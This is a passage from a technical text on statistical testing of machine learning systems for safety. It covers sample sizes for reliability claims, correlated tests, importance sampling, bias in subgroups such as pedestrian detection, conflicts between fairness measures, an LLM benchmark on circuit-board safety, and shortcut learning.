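Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, measured this break-even point for flow through porous material. With 1,000 training examples, it was about 30,000 answers on a coarse grid and 900,000 on a fine one. They also calculated that a 440-fold speedup per answer in the original Fourier neural operator paper falls to about 1.5-fold over the whole process. Which model scores better can also depend on the benchmark. In published results, the Fourier neural operator outperformed another network, U-Net, on every task in one benchmark collection, on 43% of the tasks in another and on 20% in a third.

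### When accuracy is enough

Accuracy is an adequate score when all errors are about equally serious and the test has the same mix of cases as real use. An example is a machine that sorts bolts of two sizes into bins, where either kind of mistake costs the same amount. The expected cost per bolt is then the error rate times the cost of one mistake, and no other score would improve the decision.

Very high accuracy can also be enough when the costs are unequal. Missed faults can't outnumber all errors together, so

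$$\text{miss rate} \le \frac{1-\text{accuracy}}{p}$$

If 1% of the welds in a test are defective, a model with 99.95% accuracy can miss at most 5% of the defects. A model with 99% accuracy can miss all of them, as Model A does.

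## How many tests a claim of reliability needs

Luck affects every score from a limited number of tests. A system that fails once in 50 uses has a 13% chance of passing 100 tests in a row, so 100 passes are weak evidence that a system is more reliable than that. The sign detector is allowed to miss at most one sign in 5,000, a rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, so a convincing test of it needs far more than 100 signs.

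### Tests without a failure

If a system fails each test with probability $p$, and the tests are independent, it gets through $n$ of them without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. For a limit of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, $n$ is about 15,000 approaches to a sign. Engineers call this 95% confidence because a system whose failure rate exceeds the limit would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. The probability that a system that has passed meets the limit isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how reliable the system was likely to be before the test.

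A good system can also fail this test. One that misses one sign in 50,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 26% chance of at least one miss in 15,000 approaches. Engineers can allow for this by planning a longer test that accepts one miss. The condition then becomes $(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05$, and $n$ rises to about 23,700.

| Failures allowed | Approaches needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 50,000 |
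|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 31,500 | 39% | 97% |

A system that is only twice as good as required will probably fail all three tests, so developers need a wide margin.

The engineers have to choose a row before they start testing. If they plan for no failures but extend the test to 23,700 approaches after seeing one, a system exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. If they repair the fault, they have a new system and must restart the count. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a bad repair can make software worse by any amount, and that only a long run without failures can rule this out. Retraining a neural network raises the same concern, because it can change the network's answer to any input.

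### Estimating a miss rate of one in ten

The 26,393 independent images that Pai calculates in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* support a different claim. They are for estimating how often the network misses a sign in a single image, with an error of at most 0.012. That tolerance is half the gap between the required rate of 0.1 and the rate of 0.124 that would use up the whole allowance. The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of $n$ independent results, each between 0 and 1, is likely to be from its expected value. If $R$ is the true rate and $\hat R$ the measured one,

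$$P(|\hat R - R| > \epsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

is enough to keep the probability of a larger error below $\delta$. Pai sets $\epsilon$ to 0.012 and $\delta$ to 0.001.

The formula is conservative because it holds for any distribution of results between 0 and 1, including the most variable one. A yes-or-no result has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the network misses half the images but only 0.09 when it misses a tenth of them. The normal approximation, which uses the actual variance, gives about 6,800 images for the same tolerance and confidence. Pai calls the Hoeffding figure pessimistic and mentions the normal approximation as an alternative.

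The formula is far too conservative to use for rare failures. Its one-sided version requires 37 million tests without a failure to show that the failure rate is below $2 \times 10^{-4}$, when 15,000 are enough.

Even 26,393 images would be far too few to test the system's limit. At 12 images per approach, they would cover about 2,200 approaches. If the system missed no signs in those approaches, the test would show only that it misses fewer than one sign in 730. Testing the limit takes 15,000 approaches, which would need about 180,000 images.

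### When 240 tests are worth 26

Independent tests are hard to get. Vieira and colleagues tested their network on up to 240 one-second segments of the Ottawa data, but these came from only 24 recordings. Many segments were so similar that the network gave them nearly the same score.

The effective sample size is the number of independent tests that would give an average with the same uncertainty. Suppose $n$ results come in groups of $m$, each result has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two results in a group have correlation $\rho$. The sum of one group then has variance $m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$, which is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be if the results were independent. The effective sample size is therefore

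$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With ten segments per recording and an assumed correlation of 0.9, the 240 segments are equivalent to $240/9.1$, or about 26, independent tests. If a model got all 240 right, an engineer who ignored the correlation would put the upper limit on its error rate at 1.2%. Accounting for the correlation raises the limit to about 11%.

Even a count of 26 may be too high, because the 24 recordings came from eight bearings, each recorded once when healthy and twice with damage. If a model tends to get all of a bearing's recordings right or all of them wrong, a claim about new bearings rests on eight tests, and the limit is 31%. Only two of the eight bearings had cage faults, so for cage faults alone, a perfect score would leave the limit at 78%.

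An engineer can't measure how strongly failures cluster from a run with no failures, but can estimate the correlation from the model's numerical scores or, more cautiously, count each bearing as one test.

Repeated runs of an AI agent on the same task are also not independent tests. *scBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents analyse data on gene activity in single cells, runs each of its 394 tasks three times, averages the three results, and calculates its confidence interval from the 394 averages rather than the 1,182 runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) found correlations of about 0.75 between repeated runs for several models of that year. At that correlation, three runs of one task give as much information as 1.2 independent tests, and no number of runs gives more than 1.33 independent tests would. Engineers who want a more precise estimate of how an agent will do on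 new tasks should therefore add tasks rather than runs.

### A fixed benchmark and a wider population

Repeated runs are more useful when the claim concerns only the tasks in the benchmark. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions that could have been in the set.

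Suppose a model that always gives the same answer to the same question gets 160 of 200 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy is estimated at 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 86%, because another 200 questions might have been easier or harder. If the model's answers vary, more runs will shrink the interval for benchmark accuracy towards zero, but the number of questions limits how narrow the interval for generalized accuracy can get.

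Keller and colleagues analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The most common calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. The researchers also fitted a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question. This narrowed the intervals further but required more assumptions about the data.

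A safety claim is nearly always about generalized accuracy, because people will also drive on roads that were not in the test. The interval for such a claim is valid only for a population that the test cases fairly represent.

### Rates too low to test

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing alone can't establish the failure rates required of life-critical software. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that is allowed to fail with a probability of $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour mission, so its mean time to failure is about $10^{10}$ hours. The expected wait for the first failure would be 1.1 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. To tell such a system from one that is ten times worse, with only a few per cent risk of error either way, engineers would have to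 run those 10,000 copies until the third failure, after about 342 years.

Running tests faster than real time helps only when a system receives inputs rarely. If each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate 1.3 years of testing for a system that receives one input a day, but 1.1 million years for one that receives ten a second, as flight control does. Modern hardware can process recorded images much faster than a camera takes them, but testing is then limited by the number of independent scenes with trustworthy reference answers.

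Another possible shortcut is to find faults, repair them, and extrapolate the improvement. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the mean time to failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. Progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the failure rates of six programs down to the level required for flight control, and found that reaching the last fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

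Littlewood and Strigini point out that a system with the required rate of $10^{-9}$ failures an hour has about a one-in-ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Aircraft have many such systems, so a much looser limit would be hard to defend.

The argument has had some influence on standards. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He argues that where they can, merely following a standard may mean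 missing a chance to reduce risk. Measurement seems practical for the sign detector. At two signs per flight, 15,000 approaches take 7,500 flights, which is expensive but possible.

### Miles without a crash

The same arithmetic shows how many miles driverless cars must cover to support a claim about their safety. Suppose human drivers have, in round numbers, one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is no higher. A thousand cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take six years to cover that distance.

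Showing that the fleet is better takes far longer, because a safer fleet will still have some fatal crashes. If its rate were 20% below the human rate, the upper limit would typically fall to the human rate only after about 6.8 billion miles and about 54 fatal crashes. The thousand cars would take 136 years to drive that far.

Claims about common events need fewer miles. Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles and had 80 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 100. The upper limit on the fleet's expected number of injury crashes is about 96, so the data support a claim that it has fewer than human drivers. The same data are almost no use for a claim about deaths. Human drivers would have had about one fatal crash over that distance, and a fleet with none could still have a fatal crash rate three times as high as theirs.

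Predicting fatal crashes from minor ones assumes that the ratio between them is the same for software as for people. Even for injury crashes, a comparison with human drivers is fair only if the human figures come from similar roads, hours and weather, and count the same kinds of crash. After a software update, miles driven with the earlier version are evidence about the current one only to the extent that the two behave alike.

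### Adding earlier evidence

An engineer rarely knows nothing about a system before testing it. Bayesian statistics offers a way to include that knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini describe the engineer's prior belief about the failure rate by two numbers, $a$ and $b$. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of another $t$ hours without one is

$$R(t) = \left(\frac{b + t_0}{b + t_0 + t}\right)^a$$

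When $a$ is 1, $b$ acts like hours of failure-free running that the engineer credits to the system before testing. If $b = 0$, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. An even chance of running for a billion hours without failure would require a billion hours of failure-free testing.

Prior belief can shorten the test, but a claim of ultra-high reliability then depends almost entirely on that belief. If an engineer credits a system with a million hours and then tests it for 1,000, the time it has an even chance of surviving rises from 1,000,000 hours to 1,001,000. The test adds only 0.1%, so the claim is only as sound as the engineer's reasons for the initial credit.

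For the sign detector, earlier evidence equivalent to 10,000 clean approaches would cut the number of new approaches needed from 15,000 to about 5,000. That evidence might come from an earlier version of the network, but Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software products are. A good record for the development method adds less confidence than one might hope. If engineers start with no opinion about the method and it has succeeded on all of $n$ earlier projects, the probability of success on the next is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which is 90% after eight successes. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining several kinds of evidence improves confidence, but not dramatically.

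### Simulation and the search for failures

Engineers could run 15,000 simulated approaches in much less time than 7,500 flights would take, but the result would apply only to the simulated airport. To apply it to a real one, they must assume that the simulator produces realistic images and includes every condition that matters, in the right proportions. Suppose one real approach in 1,000 has glare from a wet sign, the network always misses such signs, and the simulator never produces glare. The system may then pass any number of simulated tests but miss signs on real approaches at five times the allowed rate.

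A simulator also lets engineers concentrate on difficult cases, a method called importance sampling. They choose inputs from a distribution $q(x)$ that contains more of these cases than the operational profile $Op(x)$ does, and then correct for the choice by weighting each failure:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{Op(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

As before, $I(x_i)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose 1% of real approaches are in fog, and engineers simulate 10,000 approaches, half of them in fog. The system misses 50 signs in fog and none in clear weather, so the unweighted failure rate is 0.5%. But fog is 50 times as common in the simulation as in reality, so each miss counts as one-fiftieth of a failure and the estimate is $10^{-4}$. An ordinary sample of 10,000 approaches would include about 100 in fog and perhaps one miss, which is too few for a useful estimate.

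That $10^{-4}$ is half the allowance, but the engineers can't yet claim that the system stays within the whole allowance, because their 5,000 clean runs in clear weather only limit the miss rate there to $6 \times 10^{-4}$. If fog uses half the allowance, clear weather may use only the other half, and the engineers would need about 30,000 clean runs to show that it stays within that limit. Importance sampling saves tests only if the engineers know where the failures are. If they guess wrong, they will have few tests in the conditions where the system fails.

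A deliberate search also uses each result to choose the next input, moving towards cases that are harder for the network. Suppose a search program tries 1,000 simulated approaches and finds 40 misses, all with a low sun directly behind the sign. The program was looking for misses, and nobody knows how likely it was to try each case, so the 4% is not a failure rate. To get a rate, the engineers have to find out how often the condition occurs in use and then test random cases of it. If it occurs on one approach in 2,000 and the network misses 30% of the signs in those cases, the condition adds $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ to the failure rate, or three-quarters of the allowance.

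A search that finds no failures doesn't give an upper limit either, because the program may have searched the wrong places. Littlewood and Strigini similarly considered stress testing much more useful for finding software faults than for measuring dependability.

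## Testing for bias across conditions and groups

The rarer a condition is, the less a system's failures in it lower the overall score. Suppose a program that looks for pedestrians in photographs is right 99% of the time in ordinary weather, which accounts for 98% of its use, but only 50% of the time in heavy rain, which accounts for the other 2%. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.98 \times 0.99 + 0.02 \times 0.50 = 0.980$$

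or 98.0%. A random test of 1,000 photographs would contain about 20 taken in heavy rain, with about 10 errors, and the other 980 would produce about 10 errors as well. Making the program as good in rain as in ordinary weather would raise its score by only one point. To find the problem, engineers have to score the rain photographs as a subgroup, a set of test cases that share a condition or attribute.

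### Choosing and testing subgroups

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the subgroups before seeing any results, starting from the hazards and the specified operating conditions. Engineers who choose afterwards can nearly always find a subgroup that looks bad, or redefine "heavy rain" until it looks good.
2. Set a minimum number of cases for each subgroup. Fifty tests without a failure still allow a failure rate of 5.8%, and a limit of 1% takes 299. A random sample would need about 15,000 photographs to include that many in heavy rain, so engineers have to collect them deliberately.
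3. Report each error rate with its interval. Ten errors in 20 photographs give a rate of 50%, with a 95% interval from 27% to 73%. A subgroup passes only if the upper end of its interval is below its limit. Having no significant difference from the average isn't enough, because a small subgroup can be much worse than average without the difference being significant.
4. Allow for the number of comparisons.
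5. Examine combinations of conditions.

Step 4 matters because some subgroups will look weak by luck. If an engineer tests 40 equally good subgroups at the usual 5% significance level, and the tests are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one will look significantly worse than it should. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each subgroup's p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large by luck alone) must be below 0.00125. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. The engineer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.00125, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on, then reports every subgroup up to the last one that meets its threshold. If the five smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.002, 0.003, 0.0045 and 0.02, Bonferroni identifies one weak subgroup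 and Benjamini-Hochberg four. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a safety test better, since overlooking a weak subgroup usually does more harm than investigating a sound one.

Claims of safety need a different rule. If the engineers will release the system only when all 40 subgroups pass, they need no correction, because a system with one bad subgroup would still have to pass that subgroup's test. But if they plan to keep the subgroups that pass and exclude the rest, they need a correction, because any bad subgroup among the 40 could pass by luck. With the Bonferroni correction, showing that a subgroup's failure rate is below 1% takes 666 failure-free tests instead of 299.

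Combinations matter because a fault may need two conditions at once. Here are the errors of another invented detector.

| | Dry road | Wet road | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 72 of 7,200 (1%) | 18 of 1,800 (1%) | 1% |
| Night | 9 of 900 (1%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 5.9% |
| Both | 1% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

An engineer who looked only at the totals for night and for wet roads would find two mild weaknesses and miss the severe one on wet roads at night. Testing every combination of conditions is rarely possible, since ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations. Testing every pair of those conditions takes only 180 subgroups, and engineers can use the hazard analysis to add a few combinations of three or more.

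A subgroup can also be too broad. Fakti.bg's news report *ADAC* describes a night test of automatic braking in six cars by ADAC, the German motoring club. For each car, ADAC found a speed at which the car could still stop for a dummy without warning clothing, then used that speed in the other tests. All six cars stopped for an adult in a simple warning vest, but almost all braked too late or not at all for an adult in reflective work clothes. Only one recognised a child with reflective clothing and a school backpack, although all six had recognised a child in dark clothing. A single subgroup for "warning clothing" would have averaged the results for the vest and the work clothes, obscuring the difference between them.

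### Systematic error in measured quantities

When a model predicts a quantity, engineers should calculate its mean signed error for each sensor, site, batch of material and range of loads. For example, a model that predicts the stress in crane hooks might be tested 200 times at each of two sites. If its predictions average 6 megapascals too high at site A and 6 too low at site B, the overall mean error is zero. If the errors at each site have a standard deviation of 10 megapascals, the 95% interval for each mean is about ±1.4, so the difference between the sites is too large to be due to chance.

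The cause is harder to find if each site has its own strain gauge and its own batch of steel, so engineers have to swap one thing at a time. They can start by swapping the two gauges and repeating the tests on the same hooks. If site A's error changes from +6 to −6, the gauges need recalibrating and the model may be sound. If it stays at +6, they can swap hooks between the sites. An error that moves with the steel suggests that the model had too few examples of that batch, or no input that distinguishes it. An error that stays at the site after both swaps must have a local cause, such as temperature.

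Materials scientists have traced one such error to sampling. Instead of slow quantum-mechanical calculations, they use learned models called interatomic potentials to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (2024) compared the predictions of three such models with reference values. A mean signed error can be misleading for forces, which act in both directions. If a model predicts 8 for a force of 10 and −8 for a force of −10, the errors cancel. The study instead plotted predicted forces against reference forces and fitted a line, so a slope below 1 meant that the predicted forces were too weak. The slope was below 1 on every benchmark task, and the same pattern appeared across different kinds of chemistry in a sample of 1,000 compounds.

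*Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (2024) attributes the error to training data with too few structures far from equilibrium, and reports that the error shrank in models trained on a broader data set. *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined further training on atomic arrangements chosen by a biased model. Models trained only on those arrangements predicted energies significantly less accurately, and their simulations contained chemical reactions that don't really happen.

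An error can also come from the model itself. *A Numerical Transform of Random Forest Regressors corrects Systematically-Biased Predictions* (2020) found that random forests made the same systematic error on their own training data, even when the data were artificial and free of noise, so neither a bad sensor nor a gap in the data could explain it. Predictions with this bias are usually too high for small values and too low for large ones. *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction* (2024) explains that many models have this bias because it lowers their mean squared error. Its correction removed the bias but generally raised the mean squared error, so an engineer who chooses a model by that score alone may choose the biased one.

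The way engineers sort the cases can also create this pattern. If they group tests by measured stress, even the best possible prediction from imperfect inputs will look too low in the highest group, because that group includes more of the tests where the stress was higher than the inputs indicated. Grouping by the load set on the machine avoids this.

A small constant error matters most when someone adds up many predictions. Igel (2022), in *Remember to correct the bias when using deep learning for regression!*, notes that a deep network's errors on its training data need not sum to zero, because developers usually stop training before it reaches an exact optimum. If a model overestimates fuel use by 0.2 litres per trip and its random error is 5 litres, then over 10,000 trips the random errors will typically add up to 500 litres and the constant error to 2,000 litres. Igel recommends routinely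 adjusting the model's constant term after training. That adjustment would not help the crane model, whose errors at the two sites already average zero.

### Pedestrians by age, skin tone and lighting

Comparing errors between groups of people takes the same steps, but someone first has to judge each person's age or skin tone from a photograph. In *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) did this for 8,311 street images from four public data sets. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian's age and gender, and a third settled disagreements. One of the data sets already had skin-tone labels. The team included only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, and ran eight existing detectors on the images.

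On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the 591 children and 23.8% of the 19,524 adults. Every detector missed a significantly higher proportion of children than of adults. Li and colleagues mainly attribute this to size, because children take up fewer pixels and all detectors are worse at detecting small objects. Comparing children with adults of the same height in the image would test this explanation, though the higher miss rate is equally dangerous for children whatever its cause.

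The gap in miss rates between adults and children is a poor guide to which detector is safest. Faster R-CNN missed about 5% of adults and 26% of children, a gap of 21 points. PRNet had a smaller gap of 17 points, but it missed about 44% of adults and 61% of children, more than twice Faster R-CNN's miss rate for children. A safety requirement should therefore set a maximum miss rate for each group and use the gap only to help find causes.

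The evidence on lighting is weaker. The gap in miss rate between children and adults was 22.5 percentage points by day and 25.5 at night, but the night images contained only about 70 children. With a sample that small, a miss rate can be off by nearly 12 points in either direction, so the increase could easily be due to chance. The gap between women and men was 1.2 points overall and also grew in the dark.

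The result for skin tone changed between versions of the study. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) reported that detection was 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians. Two of the eight detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, accounted for almost all of that difference. Each missed 38.8% of dark-skinned pedestrians, against 8% and 11% of light-skinned ones, while the gap for the other six averaged 0.2 points. In the revised study, called *Bias behind the Wheel*, the overall gap is 0.44 points. On images without rain, YOLOX now misses 3.5% of dark-skinned pedestrians and 4.2% of light-skinned ones. The earlier claim still circulates, for example in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024).

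The revised figure does not prove that the detectors work equally well for everyone. The test included 789 dark-skinned and 2,724 light-skinned pedestrians, all from one data set. For a detector that misses 30% of pedestrians, a sample of that size can measure the gap between the two groups only to within about 3.6 percentage points. The press release also quotes Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, as being "quite sure" that car makers' systems have the same biases, because makers usually build on the same open-source software. That inference is doubtful, since the study tested only camera-based detectors, and a car with lidar or radar has other ways to detect a person.

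In a larger study, *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, using recorded joint positions to classify each person's pose automatically. The detectors did worse on people whose legs were together, whose arms were straight, or who were seen from the side. The side view matters most because drivers usually see people crossing the road from that angle. Hiding a person's lower body raised the miss rate more than hiding the head or upper body.

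With so many pedestrians, almost any difference is statistically significant. Between two halves of this data set, miss rates of 10.0% and 10.3% would be. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's $h$, which measures the size of a difference regardless of the number of cases:

$$h = 2\left(\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - \arcsin\sqrt{p_2}\right)$$

For 10.0% and 10.3%, $h$ is about 0.01, which is negligible. Faster R-CNN missed 26% of children and 5% of adults, which gives an $h$ of about 0.6. Khoshkdahan and colleagues treat this level as high impact.

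### Why fairness measures conflict

Both pedestrian studies compare only miss rates. They can't compare false alarms between groups, because a false detection involves no actual person whose age or skin tone could be recorded. Where a system classifies people who are always present, engineers can require equal miss rates, equal precision (an alarm is equally likely to be right in each group), or equal calibration (a stated probability means the same in each group). These requirements can conflict when prevalence differs between the groups.

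The table compares two possible alarms for drowsy lorry drivers. In this example, night drivers are drowsy at 20% of checks and day drivers at 2%.

| | Night drivers | Day drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm 1: miss rate | 10% | 10% |
| Alarm 1: false-alarm rate | 10% | 10% |
| Alarm 1: precision | 69% | 16% |
| Alarm 2: miss rate | 3% | 49% |
| Alarm 2: false-alarm rate | 23% | 1% |
| Alarm 2: precision | 51% | 51% |

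Alarm 1 has equal error rates, but five out of six warnings to day drivers are false. Alarm 2 is perfectly calibrated in both groups. At each check it outputs a drowsiness probability of either 1% or 51%, and it sounds at 51%. In 1,000 checks of each group, 380 night drivers and 20 day drivers get the higher figure. About 10 of those 20 day drivers are drowsy, but so are about 10 of the 980 who get the lower figure, so the alarm misses about half of the drowsy day drivers.

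No adjustment can remove the conflict entirely. If $p$ is the prevalence, $m$ the miss rate and $v$ the precision, the definition of precision gives the false-alarm rate as

$$f = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-m)$$

Two groups with the same $m$ and $v$ but different $p$ must have different false-alarm rates, unless the alarm never gives a false alarm or never detects anyone. Day drivers would need a false-alarm rate of 0.8% instead of 10% to have Alarm 1's miss rate and the same precision as night drivers.

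Engineers therefore have to decide which measure to put first according to the harm. A drowsy lorry driver can kill people, so a limit on the miss rate in each group comes first, and Alarm 2 fails it. Lowering its threshold wouldn't help, because it would then sound at every check. The engineers need a detector that better separates drowsy drivers from alert ones, which can improve all three measures at once.

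### Language models judging circuit boards

Subgroup scores are just as useful for language models that give engineering advice. In *BoardSafety*, Yang, Wang and Liu (2026) tested whether such models can judge if an operation is safe for a particular development board, a small circuit board for building prototypes. A 9-volt supply suits an Arduino Due, which accepts 6 to 16 volts, but exceeds the 5.5-volt limit of an Arduino MKR WiFi 1010. Google's Gemma-3-12B classified the supply as safe for both boards, although its prompt included each board's limits.

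The team extracted 490 rules from 30 manufacturers' documents and created 298 scenarios for 46 boards. They compared each scenario with the rule to set the right answer as "safe", "unsafe" or "insufficient information", and then a language model put the scenario into words. Six models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters answered every scenario under four conditions, with or without the board's rules and with or without a prompt for step-by-step reasoning.

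Gemma-3-12B had the highest accuracy, 69.1%, when given both the rules and the reasoning prompt. Always answering "unsafe" would score 48.3%, and only four of the 24 combinations of model and condition were clearly better than that. Here are Gemma's results by type of scenario, with intervals calculated by the Wilson method, which Yang and colleagues also used.

| Scenario | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
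|---|---|---|---|
| Well within the limits | 50 of 58 | 86% | 75–93% |
| Same operation on two different boards | 26 of 32 | 81% | 65–91% |
| Clear violation | 87 of 113 | 77% | 68–84% |
| Explicitly permitted by the maker | 16 of 24 | 67% | 47–82% |
| Just inside or outside a limit | 19 of 30 | 63% | 46–78% |
| Needed information missing | 8 of 41 | 19.5% | 10–34% |
| All | 206 of 298 | 69.1% | 64–74% |

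The result for missing information is solid despite the small sample. It shows a serious weakness in the models, since people asking for advice often leave out something important. Of the 27 scenarios that all six models got wrong under this condition, 26 lacked needed information.

Gemma's accuracy of 63% near a limit isn't clearly different from its overall score. The pairs of scenarios are more informative because they test whether a model responds to the limit at all, which an accuracy percentage can't show. Each of the 15 pairs described the same operation at 95% and at 105% of a limit, and Gemma got both right in only four. Since it got 19 of the 30 scenarios right, it must have got exactly one right in each of the other 11 pairs, as a model would if it gave the same verdict on both sides of the limit.

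Supplying the rules and asking for reasoning also changed which errors the models made. On average across the six models, the share of unsafe operations called safe fell from 66.3% to 24.7%, while the share of safe operations called unsafe rose from 35.4% to 48.2%. All six models are small, so larger ones may do much better. Human reviewers checked about a third of the final scenarios.

### Searching for weak subgroups automatically

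Engineers can't list every subgroup in advance. Slice discovery algorithms look for the ones they missed by grouping similar test cases that the model often gets wrong. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) describes how a person then looks at a group, guesses what its members have in common, and tests the guess.

An automated search for subgroups with high error rates makes a very large number of comparisons. If a model has an error rate of 5% everywhere, and an algorithm divides 4,000 test cases into 200 groups of 20, about three groups will have error rates of 20% or more by chance. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) warns of this problem in small samples, and compares the Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg methods with alpha-investing. Alpha-investing starts with an allowance for false discoveries, uses some of it on each test and adds to it after each discovery,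 so it works best when the subgroups most likely to have problems are tested first. The subgroups found can also overlap. On US census data, the paper's search reported married people and husbands as two separate problems.

Statistical correction doesn't help if a person misreads what a group has in common. Suppose an algorithm finds 30 photographs of people with umbrellas, and the detector missed 12 of them. The test set may contain another 270 umbrella photographs that the algorithm left out because the detector handled them well. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) reports that a model that does badly on a discovered group often does no worse than usual on the full set of cases that fit the group's description. It recommends using automatic search to suggest hypotheses, and offers a tool for testing them that collects every case fitting a description.

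The test has to use fresh data, because the algorithm chose the original cases partly for their errors. For the umbrellas, engineers would define the group in writing, collect new photographs that fit the definition without looking at the detector's answers, and score them like any other subgroup. If the detector misses 5 of 100, its usual rate, the 12 misses in 30 came from the way the algorithm chose the photographs. If it misses 40, the engineers have found a real weakness and can add umbrellas to the list for every later test.

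## Testing for spurious correlations

A subgroup score shows where a model fails but not why. A model that misses cracks in parts from one factory may have had too few examples from there, or it may rely on a feature that happened to accompany cracks in the training data. More data of the same kind can fix a shortage of examples, but it can't remove a spurious correlation, because the new data will contain it too.

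### Why training rewards shortcuts

Suppose an engineer trains a model to find cracks in metal castings from photographs. A camera above a conveyor takes most of the photographs of uncracked castings, but workers photograph most of the cracked ones at a repair bench, where the background is darker. Half the castings are cracked. The background indicates the right answer in 98% of the photographs, while the marks of the cracks are faint and indicate it in only 95%.

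The training loss depends only on how well the outputs match the labels, so it makes no difference whether a cue has anything to do with cracks. If the two signals err independently, the best way to combine them is to give each a weight of

$$w = \ln\frac{r}{1-r}$$

where $r$ is the share of photographs in which the signal is right. The background gets a weight of 3.9 and the crack marks 2.9, so the background wins whenever they disagree. The best possible model for this collection is therefore right on 98% of the photographs and wrong on every casting with a misleading background. On the conveyor, where the background is always light, it would find no cracks at all. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

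A test set from the same collection as the training data has the same backgrounds, so a model that relies on them scores 98% there too. A model that ignored the background would score 95%, so an engineer who chose by test score would reject it.

Any step that treats the classes differently can create such a cue. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes tissue images from two hospitals whose equipment gives them different colour casts. If one hospital mostly screens healthy people and the other treats cancer, the colour predicts cancer. In the bearing tests, the cue was the identity of the bearing. Labelling can also create a cue. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers sometimes label recorded network traffic by its internet addresses. A model that sees the addresses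 can then get the label directly from them.

### Equal scores from different rules

When several rules fit the data equally well, the data do not determine which one a model will learn. Because of this problem, called underspecification, models with the same test score can behave very differently in use.

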